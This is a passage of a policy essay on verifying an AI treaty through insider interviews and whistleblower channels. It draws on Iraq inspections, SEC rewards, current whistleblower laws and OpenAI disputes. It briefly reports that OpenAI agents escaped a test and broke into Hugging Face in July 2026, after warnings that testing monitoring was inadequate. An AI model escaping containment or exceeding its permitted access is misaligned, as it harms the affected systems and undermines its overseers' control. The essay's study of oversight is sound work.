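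On 20 January 2003 Iraq promised to "encourage" people to accept private interviews. Three people who had refused changed their minds in early February, just before the next round of talks, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). The timing suggests that the government had a lot of influence over who agreed. Tape recorders then became an obstacle. Reuters reported on 18 February that inspectors had still held only three private interviews without a tape. According to the IAEA, an interview with a chemical researcher failed in March because the researcher insisted on a tape recorder. It was the fifth interview since 28 February to fail over a condition set by the interviewee, though nine others had gone ahead.

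The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) gives the final count as 14 private interviews out of 54 requested.

Iraq also withheld names. When UNMOVIC asked for the names of everyone who had worked on the weapons programmes, Iraq left out people it had named in an earlier declaration. It later supplied 31 lists of scientists, five of which named people who had handled or destroyed banned material. Some of those people had helped to destroy anthrax, which was one of the most important unresolved issues, but the inspectors had to leave before they could interview them.

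Threats are harder to document. On 5 February 2003 the American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had warned its scientists that they and their families would face serious consequences if they revealed secrets, and had made them sign papers acknowledging that doing so was punishable by death. Powell relied on intelligence that outsiders couldn't check, and other claims in the same speech turned out to be false. But the regime was violent enough that its scientists had reason to fear talking even without an explicit threat.

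Iraqi witnesses were sometimes right. American officials claimed that Iraq had bought high-strength aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. Iraqi engineers said the tubes were for 81-millimetre rockets. IAEA inspectors compared this account with design documents, purchase records, minutes of meetings and samples, and on 7 March the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. The Iraq Survey Group later reached the same conclusion. The inspectors didn't have to judge whether the engineers looked honest, because they could check their account against documents. Few documents covered the destruction of Iraq's anthrax, so Iraqi denials that any remained convinced hardly anyone.

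Investigators later established that Iraq had essentially no banned stocks left, yet 40 of the 54 private interviews never happened, so the refusals were poor evidence of hidden weapons. Someone who insists on taping the interview may simply want to prove to the security service that they gave nothing away. A frightened witness would behave in much the same way whether or not there was anything to find, though it is reasonable to blame a state for creating that fear.

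Interviews in Iraq remained difficult after the regime fell, although Blix had hoped in June 2003 that witnesses would "no longer be inhibited" (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003). According to Salon's *Botched investigation* (2005), Charles Duelfer of the Iraq Survey Group later reported that American forces had in many cases detained the wrong people and used "inexperienced and uninformed" interrogators. He estimated that 105 scientists and officials were still in detention two years after the invasion. A detained scientist no longer fears the old government, but he wants to go home, which gives him a new reason to tell his questioners what they want to hear. Privacy and safety matter, but interviewers also need to know enough about the subject to recognise a good answer.

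### The honest witness who doesn't know

All of these methods are designed to detect lies, so they can't identify a witness who is honestly mistaken. Hussein Kamel, for example, gave the wrong end date for Iraq's work on VX, and nobody knows whether he was mistaken or lying.

Compartmentalisation leaves many people honestly ignorant of their leaders' decisions and plans. The Iraq Survey Group found that only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to halt nuclear work. It also found no written plan for reviving the weapons programmes. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, his lieutenants knew he wanted to revive them because of their long association with him and his rare spoken remarks. Most Iraqi scientists could therefore have told the inspectors what their own laboratory was doing, but not what the government intended.

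An AI company could keep its engineers from knowing that they are contributing to a forbidden training run. Suppose an engineer prepares data for what her manager calls a translation model, and another team uses the data in a forbidden run. If a verifier asks whether she has worked on a forbidden model, she will say no. She would pass a perfect lie detector, and her answer would match her colleagues' answers. The verifier would learn more by asking how much data she prepared and where she sent it. If she delivered fifteen trillion words and the declared translation model used one trillion, her honest answer would reveal fourteen trillion words that the translation model doesn't account for.

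A sincere denial is very weak evidence unless the witness would have known about a violation. If 40 of the 4,000 employees at the declared sites know something about a hidden site, the other 99% can honestly say they know nothing about one. If there is no hidden site, all 4,000 can. A single denial, even one known to be honest, therefore barely changes the odds that a hidden site exists. Before giving weight to a denial, the interviewer should find out which buildings, budgets and meetings the person had access to.

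### Which remedy meets which obstruction

| Obstruction | What helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A minder in the room | A private room that the verifier secures | Staff who ask for a minder out of fear |
| A demand for a tape | A ban on recordings that leave the room | Staff can't prove to their employer that they kept quiet |
| Coaching | Same-day interviews and withheld evidence | A small group with a well-rehearsed story |
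| Threats to families | Interviews abroad, with the family and an offer of asylum | Relatives and friends who stay behind |
| Missing or substituted staff | Lists from outside sources and questions about the job | People whom no outside source names |
| Refusal | Compulsory attendance for everybody selected | People who attend and say nothing |

Joint supervision suits Baker and colleagues' method of checking a declaration on a computer, because neither side's representative can see the screen. In a spoken interview, the employer's representative would hear the answers and so would act as a minder. Scher's suggestion that a researcher's own country oversee the interview has the same problem, since in Iraq it would have put a government official back in the room. Letting the official watch through a soundproof window might be a fair compromise, because they could see that nobody was mistreating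 the researcher but couldn't hear the answers.

Baker and colleagues also propose making every employee's visit to the verifier the same length, so that nobody stands out by staying longer to report something. By contrast, a UN spokesman in Baghdad announced that inspectors had questioned a senior scientist for about four hours and a missile expert for about two and a half, according to UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward*. Iraqi officials could probably work out who had said the most. Visits of equal length would have hidden this, but only if attendance had been routine. If 14 people accept an interview and 40 don't, the 14 stand out however long they stay. Equal visits also don't prevent coaching, and they may help a coached witness, who knows in advance how long the story has to last.

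Of these remedies, only interviews abroad take the witness out of the state's reach. Blix concluded in March 2003 that it was difficult to rule out undue influence inside Iraq, and he planned to request interviews abroad, but UNMOVIC left before any took place. The United States had been pressing the inspectors to use this power, but Gulf News reported that ElBaradei first wanted Washington's assurance that the scientists could get asylum or return safely. Safe return is harder to guarantee, because the verifier can't protect a witness who has gone home. A witness who hopes for asylum, however, may exaggerate to seem valuable.

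Sending AI researchers abroad for interviews would also look a lot like recruitment to their government, because a leading researcher could be worth more to a rival than anything said in the interview. A treaty could reduce this concern by requiring a neutral third country and limiting such interviews to a few people each year whose earlier answers conflicted with evidence. Even then, the United States and China would probably agree to private rooms and equal visits long before they agreed to interviews abroad.

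## Whistleblower channels and how they are built

An engineer who would deny everything in an interview her government arranged may still want to report what she has seen if she can choose when and to whom she speaks. The management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli gave the standard definition of whistleblowing in 1985: a current or former member of an organisation discloses an illegal, immoral or illegitimate practice under the employer's control to somebody who may be able to act on it.

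In verification, a whistleblower reports a suspected violation of the agreed rule. An engineer who complains about her pay or argues publicly that the treaty's compute limit is too generous isn't a whistleblower in this sense. Baker and colleagues propose that staff report forbidden AI work, false declarations and attempts to defeat another verification method, such as tampering with a data centre's power sensors.

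### Who receives the report

An insider can report to the employer, a domestic regulator, an international verifier or the public. The employer can often act fastest, and trade secrets stay inside the company. But the manager who reads the report may have ordered the violation, and the report reveals that someone objects. A domestic regulator can demand documents and fine the company. An international verifier can compare the report with the state's declaration and request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, but it has no power over the insider's employer or prosecutors who might charge the insider. A public report, usually made through a journalist, is the hardest to suppress, but it may also reveal valuable secrets and give the violator time to move chips before inspectors arrive.

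If a company hides a training run from its own government, the regulator and the police have no reason to side with the company, and a court can order it to rehire an engineer it dismissed for reporting the run. If the government ordered the run, all of these institutions work for the violator. The engineer then risks prison for revealing state secrets, and the government she wants to report runs the official hotline.

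The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is a bill that would protect AI workers from retaliation. It covers lawful disclosures to the employer, regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General and Congress, but not to an international verifier. If an American agency secretly broke an AI treaty, an engineer could tell a member of Congress, who doesn't work for the president. But if she told a foreign inspector about a classified project, she might be committing a crime, and the bill would not protect her. Each party to a treaty would therefore have to change its secrecy laws so that its citizens could legally report a violation to the verifier.

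### Inspection by the people

Disarmament researchers proposed something similar during the Cold War. *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), edited by Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, discussed "inspection by the people", in which ordinary citizens would report secret weapons work to an international body. William Evan's chapter gave poll results from six countries. In most, a majority said they would make such a report, though telling a pollster this carries none of the risk of doing it.

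Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, developed the idea in 1993 under the name "societal verification". He wanted a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons to require every state to pass a law giving citizens the right and duty to report violations to an international authority. Such a law could be useful even before anyone reported a violation, because refusing to pass it would make other states suspicious. Once a state had passed the law, it would also find it hard to call someone who reported a violation a traitor. A model treaty that Costa Rica submitted to the United Nations in 1997 included protection for people who report violations, but governments have not adopted it.

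A dictatorship could pass the law and then jail anyone who used it. Rotblat's proposal also depends on citizens putting a treaty above loyalty to their government, and the states that most need watching work hard to prevent that. With AI, few citizens could recognise a violation. A neighbour may notice a windowless building with a lot of cooling equipment but can't tell whether anybody has declared it or what the computers inside are doing. Societal verification of AI would therefore rely mostly on employees, contractors and suppliers.

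### The parts of a channel

In the running example, only about 40 of the 300 people at the hidden data centre are AI researchers. A channel open only to a developer's research staff would exclude the guards, technicians and purchasing clerks, who also know that the building exists. Channels should also accept reports from former staff, since some people speak only after they have left.

Suppliers may notice attempts to defeat the technical checks. A person with chip-manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip design requires several sign-offs and leaves a paper trail, so many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a change meant to falsify a chip's logs. A state tampering with chips might also need hardware security researchers. One academic estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students. A verifier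 could contact nearly all of them individually and explain how to report tampering.

As AI systems take over engineering work, a violation may need fewer human accomplices. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require developers to train their AI engineering systems to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A developer that wanted to cheat could remove that training, but whoever removed it could report it. This safeguard would be weak against a small, loyal team, and automation makes such teams possible.

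Insiders also need to know what to report. Scher and colleagues would use whistleblowers both to find chips and to enforce a ban on certain AI research, and the chip rule is much easier to explain to staff. Their draft treaty forbids clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents (two standard eight-H100 servers) outside monitored facilities. A technician who sees three such servers in an unmonitored building has seen a violation, whatever the chips are doing. But someone who overhears a conversation about a better training method can't easily tell whether the research is legal. Reports of forbidden research will therefore need more expert judgement, even though the verifier has fewer other ways to detect such research.

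A whistleblower channel can offer anonymity, where the verifier never learns the reporter's name, or confidentiality, where the verifier knows the name and keeps it secret. An anonymous reporter doesn't have to trust the verifier's security. But the verifier can't protect or reward someone it can't identify, and may not be able to ask them follow-up questions. A two-way mailbox with a code number makes follow-up questions possible if the reporter can open it safely.

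Requiring proof before accepting a report pushes staff to copy documents, which endangers them and alarms companies with secrets to protect. Most whistleblower laws instead require only a reasonable belief. The verifier can then ask for details that others can check, such as an address, a delivery date or the name of the firm that installed the electrical transformers. These details can lead inspectors to a useful discovery even if the reporter is wrong about what the site is for.

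Investigators need enough technical knowledge to follow up a report, and the reporter needs to know that somebody has read it. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, recommends investigators with AI expertise and warns that people who get no prompt response are more likely to take their complaints outside the company. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive requires an employer to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and to say within three months what it has done or plans to do. Such messages would be risky for somebody whose government reads her email, so a treaty verifier would have to deliver the feedback in person.

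### A building the verifier controls

Encryption protects a message in transit, but it doesn't help an engineer whose government films her desk or has planted software that copies her screen. Baker and colleagues point out that standard tools such as VPNs or Tor, which hides the source of internet traffic, weren't designed for people in her position. Because the state could also block or alter her message, they want staff to be able to report in person, in the same verifier-secured building they propose for interviews.

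So that she doesn't stand out by going there, Baker and colleagues would have the agreement oblige the inspected party to send various relevant employees on regular visits. With invented numbers, a version that covers all relevant staff could work as follows:

1. The employer lists 4,000 relevant staff, and the verifier compares the list with outside sources.
2. The employer sends each of them to the building twice a year, whether or not they want to go.
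3. Each visitor spends twenty minutes alone with the verifier's staff, who ask everybody the same opening questions.
4. Most visitors have nothing to report. Anyone who does can describe the suspected violation, within the same limits on disclosure as in an interview.

This comes to 8,000 visits and about 2,700 hours a year, or 11 hours per working day. Two rooms would be enough, so the scheme is cheap compared with putting sensors on a million chips.

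The crowd of visitors protects the reporter less than one would expect from these numbers, though. About 32 people visit each working day. If inspectors arrive at the hidden site the morning after her visit, the state will look first at those 32. If the verifier waits three months, about 2,000 people will have visited. But if only six of them knew about the site, the state has six suspects, however long the verifier has waited. Compartmentalisation therefore makes witnesses both rare and easy to identify. The verifier can reduce the danger by using the report to look for independent evidence, such as an electricity contract or a satellite image, and basing its inspection request on that evidence. It could also carry out enough challenge inspections at compliant sites that one at the hidden site wouldn't point to an informer.

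To reach people who know about the hidden site, the verifier would have to extend the visits to construction firms, equipment suppliers and people who have changed jobs. Baker and colleagues think that Tor or similar tools may be good enough for employees whom the state doesn't watch closely, and an electrician who worked at the site for a month may well be one of them. But the state could easily spread a rumour that it had bugged the building, and the verifier would find that hard to disprove.

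Some whistleblowers will need to leave the country, and Baker and colleagues list asylum or refugee status as a possible incentive. Ordinary refugee law may not be enough, because it protects people who fear persecution on grounds such as political opinion, and a state will say it is only prosecuting someone for revealing secrets. A treaty could instead promise the whistleblower and her close family residence in another member state. The promise would have to hold even if the verifier could not confirm her report, since the state may punish her anyway. Her departure would alert the state and end her access to the site, so the verifier would want to collect whatever it needed first, while she would want to leave as soon as possible.

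### Paying for reports

The best working model of a whistleblower reward programme is the one at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets for shares and other investments. Congress created the programme in 2010, after the financial crisis. An insider sends the SEC information it doesn't already have, through a lawyer if she wants to stay anonymous. If that information leads to a successful case with monetary sanctions of more than $1 million, she can apply for an award of 10% to 30% of the money collected.

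Awards vary a lot from year to year. The SEC awarded about $600 million in 2023, including almost $279 million to one recipient. Because awards are capped at 30% of the money collected, the rewarded tips must have brought in at least $2 billion. Debevoise reports that the SEC awarded only $60 million in the 2025 fiscal year. It attributes the drop partly to closer scrutiny of claims and notes that the Trump administration has generally given awards less emphasis. Someone risking her career needs to know that the next government will still pay, so a treaty should fix the award formula in advance and prevent any one government from controlling the money.

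The SEC pays whistleblowers abroad, but it can't protect them as well as it protects Americans. In 2014 an American appeals court held that the programme's ban on retaliation didn't cover a Taiwanese compliance officer who had worked for Siemens in China. A treaty verifier would have the same difficulty protecting any employee of a hostile state.

Treaty negotiators would also have to decide whether to pay accomplices. The SEC can pay people who took part in the wrongdoing, though usually at a lower rate. A pilot programme that the US Justice Department started in 2024 instead excludes anyone involved in the crime. The SEC's rule suits verification better, because almost everyone who could describe a forbidden training run in detail will have worked on it.

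Rewards for new information can also make accomplices distrust one another. If the verifier pays only the first of the 300 people to report the hidden site, each of them has to worry that someone else will report it first. The Justice Department's pilot puts similar pressure on companies. They can escape prosecution by reporting themselves within 120 days of an internal complaint, but the employee who complained may already have gone to the prosecutors. Debevoise warns that this could lead employees to skip internal channels. That would be a problem for a company trying to run an honest internal channel, though it may not matter to a treaty verifier.

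The SEC's awards depend on fines, and a treaty violation may not produce any. The treaty's members could instead pay into a fund beforehand or let the verifier sell confiscated chips. At the price Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips in the hidden data centre cost around $3 billion, so an award of $30 million would be only 1% of that.

Critics object that rewards attract false claims. Baker and colleagues would pay only for allegations that the verifier can confirm independently, which removes most of the incentive to lie. But a big award can tempt liars even if the verifier rarely makes mistakes. A false claim for $30 million with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success is worth $30,000 on average. The verifier therefore also needs a way to punish lying. The SEC requires people to submit tips under penalty of perjury, and it can bar those who repeatedly file frivolous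 claims. The threat of a perjury charge is unlikely to deter an anonymous foreigner, so a treaty verifier would have to rely more on its own checks.

Useless reports can also overwhelm investigators. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Investigators can easily recognise thousands of tips from the same two people, but a government that wanted to disable a treaty channel could send thousands of plausible reports under different names. Taking reports in person would make this much harder.

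Some evidence suggests that financial rewards bring out true reports. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, and an engineer who reports under a dictatorship risks more than an accountant who could be fired. Still, the gap is large enough to make rewards worth trying.

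The objection that rewards pay people to betray their country is harder to answer. A state could dismiss every report as the work of a paid agent, and a large payment would make that easier to believe. It might also deter someone who wanted to act on conscience. The best answer is for the treaty to set the reward, so that each state has agreed in advance that its citizens may collect it. The amount should be the same in every member state, and whistleblowers should be free to refuse it. A payment from a joint fund for reporting a treaty violation would then be very different from a payment by a rival's intelligence service for model weights. Even so, a government may prefer no treaty to one that offers its best engineers $30 million to inform on it. Such a government may agree only to protection and asylum for whistleblowers.

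### The law in December 2026

No current law creates a channel to an international AI verifier. Existing laws cover reports to domestic authorities, and they differ most in how they treat warnings about danger that breaks no rule. Suppose an OpenAI employee had foreseen that the company's agents might escape a test and break into Hugging Face, as they did in July 2026, and had warned the government. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that it is unclear whether American law would have protected the employee. The federal law that protects warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" covers only government employees. Most protections for private employees apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only violations of law.

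California's SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. They can report even a lawful act if it creates a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The law does not protect a contractor who installs servers. An engineer outside the protected group has to rely on California's general labour law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

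SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and inform its officers and directors of reports at least quarterly. This keeps a middle manager from quietly discarding a warning, but it helps little if the directors approved the violation.

New York's general labour law goes further by protecting employees and individual contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a confidential online portal, which offers no reward. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, her office can act on these reports under existing data security and computer crime laws,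 and will be able to use the RAISE Act from January 2027.

The European Commission's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors, suppliers' staff, former employees and job applicants. An employer who punishes someone for reporting has to prove that the punishment had another reason. The directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a legal duty to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a known danger may be a breach. But the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which is where a state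 would be most likely to put a forbidden project.

The American bill would protect warnings about dangerous conduct even when that conduct is lawful. It covers reports of any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, as well as violations of federal law and security lapses that could let somebody steal advanced AI. It protects current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe what they report. Anyone punished by an employer for reporting could complain to the Labor Department and, if it hadn't decided within 180 days, go to federal court. Remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, but the bill offers no rewards for reporting. Employment contracts could not waive these rights.

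Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and 22 groups signed a letter supporting it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, he tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take their seats in January, it will have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both houses. The bill already has sponsors from both parties, so the change in control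 may not determine whether it passes.

China has general channels for reporting violations to its own authorities. Its Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report conduct that endangers network security and requires officials to keep the reporter's identity confidential. Under rules from 2021, market regulators can pay up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for reports of serious violations, with higher rates for insiders. These channels could help Beijing catch a company that hid a training run from it. They don't cover reports to a foreign verifier, and a report about a state project could lead to prosecution under China's espionage and state secrets laws. Since 2022, the state security authorities have also had formal rules for rewarding citizens who report threats to national security, so a colleague could earn money by turning the whistleblower in.

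| Law | Lawful but dangerous act | Contractors | Staff abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if the risk is catastrophic | No | No explicit cover |
| New York's labour law | Yes, for danger to public health or safety | Yes, individuals | No explicit cover |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Only if it defeats the purpose of a rule | Yes, and suppliers' staff | No nationality test, but hard to enforce outside the EU |
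| American bill (pending) | Yes | Yes | No explicit cover |
| China's general rules | No, violations only | Anyone may report violations | No protection for reports to a foreign verifier |

The last column matters most for a treaty. Foreign nationals who work in California or New York can normally use the local law, but an engineer in Shenzhen can't get her job back through a California court. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to strengthen the American bill before it passes. Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, but they are right in their main complaint about existing law, which is that many of the dangers AI staff worry about are not yet illegal.

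A treaty would reduce that problem, because training above the limit would itself be illegal. It would be harder to add the verifier to each country's list of permitted recipients and to cover everyone who builds, powers or guards a data centre.

### Company policies and independent services

A company's own channel can resolve many problems before they become violations, but outsiders can judge it only if the company publishes its rules. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only leading developer to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had described part of its system in its safety policy, including a way for staff to anonymously report possible breaches of that policy. SB 53 requires large developers to have an internal channel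 but doesn't require them to publish how it works.

Even a full policy shows only how the channel should work. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, Koch's organisation, has campaigned for companies to publish their policies with evidence that the channels work. Useful evidence would include how many reports arrived, how long investigations took and how many of the people who made reports left the company within a year. A regulator or treaty verifier could collect the same figures from every developer. If a company of 4,000 people recorded no reports in three years, it might have very few problems, or its staff might not trust the channel.

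Independent services help people who aren't ready to report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs one called Third Opinion, which lets insiders ask outside experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. For example, an engineer could ask whether a pattern of chip use makes sense for a weather model, before deciding whether to accuse anyone. This would be particularly useful in a compartmentalised project, where each person has seen too little to be sure.

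Psst.org, a non-profit organisation for technology workers, offers an encrypted "digital safe". Workers deposit what they know, and the organisation's lawyers look for other people's deposits about the same problem. If they find a match, the workers can come forward together rather than alone. The drawback for verification is that a forbidden training run may continue before inspectors see the first deposit. A treaty verifier could avoid this by letting each reporter choose between immediate action and waiting for a match.

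These services can find lawyers and experts, but they can't order an inspection or grant asylum. They also work mostly online and in countries where non-profits can operate freely. An engineer whose government monitors her screen can't rely on them in place of a physical site that her employer must send her to.

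## How reports are suppressed, and how they mislead

Reporting can fail at any stage, from an insider recognising a violation to somebody acting on the report. A purchasing clerk at a hidden data centre may never learn what the equipment is for. A technician may know that a large training run is under way but assume that the government has declared it. An engineer may recognise the violation but decide that reporting it isn't worth a prison sentence, and a colleague who would take that risk may have no safe way to reach the verifier. If a report does arrive, the recipient may not believe it, or may believe it and do nothing.

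If an insider had an 80% chance of getting past each of these six obstacles, the chance of getting past all six would be 0.8^6, or about 26%. Removing one obstacle would raise it only to 33%. The numbers are invented, and the obstacles aren't independent, since somebody who expects to be ignored has less reason to take a risk. But the multiplication shows why a large reward, for example, achieves little in a project whose staff don't know they are breaking a rule.

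Disbelief and inaction are easy to overlook because they come after the whistleblower has made a sound report. Starting in 2000, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos repeatedly told the SEC that Bernard Madoff's investment business was a fraud. He gave mathematical reasons, but investigators never followed them up properly, and the fraud continued until it collapsed in December 2008.

OpenAI may be a recent example of inaction. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to the company on 29 October about two employees who had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers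 took this account from The New York Times. If it is accurate, the executives did not dispute the warning.

### Thirty people who reported

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied people whose reports did get through. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes per case reading interviews and press reports, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the motives. They marked an answer as unclear when the sources didn't settle it, so many of their results are ranges. At least 17 of the 30 people (57%) suffered retaliation, and as many as 20 (67%) may have.

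| What Beri and Baker found | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive, alone or with others | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Made their first report outside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their last report outside the organisation | At least 83% |
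| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |

Half of these people first reported inside the organisation, and most of those later reported outside it. An external verifier will therefore often hear from somebody whose employer already knows about the complaint and has had time to move evidence. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That was fast enough in this sample, where wrongdoing that was ongoing and had a known end typically lasted about three years. It may be too slow for a forbidden training run, which could be over in ninety days.

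Fear of retaliation held back at least 43% of the whistleblowers before they reported, and at least 40% doubted that anybody would act. These similar figures suggest that a verifier could gain about as much from visibly following up on reports as from protecting the people who make them.

The sample is seriously limited, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, because it includes only people who reported successfully and became known for it. It leaves out anyone who stayed silent or gave up after being ignored. This could make the retaliation rate too high or too low, because a dramatic punishment helps make a case famous, while an effective one may keep it from becoming known. The sample is also small. Even a representative sample of 30 with these results would be compatible with a true retaliation rate of about 40% to 80%.

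Selection bias probably also partly explains the finding that nearly everyone understood the wrongdoing. People who see only one piece of a violation rarely become well-known whistleblowers, and compartmentalisation is meant to keep most of a project's staff from seeing more than that.

Selection almost certainly explains much of the low figure for anonymity. *Anonymous Sources*, a list compiled by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, covers 30 selected cases of anonymous disclosure about AI companies between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. The organisation says this is more than all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. Most of these insiders went to journalists. The list comes from a campaigning group and includes some ordinary business leaks, but it shows that AI staff often speak anonymously.

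The moral motives are more believable. Beri and Baker point to a separate study of whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry, whose main motives were integrity, justice and altruism even though they could claim a share of any money recovered.

### Buying silence in advance

A company can suppress reports without punishing anyone if it gets staff to promise silence beforehand. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity he stood to lose was worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

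Vox published the terms in May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former staff that they would keep their equity and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual.

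OpenAI may well have been telling the truth when it said it had never used the clause. The threat was enough to keep employees quiet, and the company had no reason to carry it out against someone who signed and said nothing. A study of retaliation would count no cases. A verifier should therefore read employment and exit contracts as well as ask how many people a company has punished.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (printed in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed. In July whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's contracts had also required staff to get the company's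 consent before giving information to federal authorities. That requirement would have obstructed verification more directly than a ban on public criticism.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey, Maxwell Zeff and Berber Jin reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

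OpenAI immediately said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information. On 9 October its research leaders added that the company had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published the day before. They also said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company has not publicly said what sensitive information it meant.

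Critics saw the firings as retaliation. Greg Casar, who later led the House Democrats' letter, said that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", as Common Dreams reported on the day the story broke. The researchers say that OpenAI gave them different reasons. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak's account that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. She says that OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

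A second Wall Street Journal article gave more details in late October, and the Hindustan Times reprinted it as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. According to the article, OpenAI opened a leak investigation after a news story of 1 September about the design of its Astra model, which reportedly revealed less of its reasoning than earlier models. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research and had helped METR analyse the Hugging Face logs. Balesni said he had sent Greenblatt a proposal about keeping AI reasoning visible, but only after removing company secrets and getting permission to discuss it with him. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information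 with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

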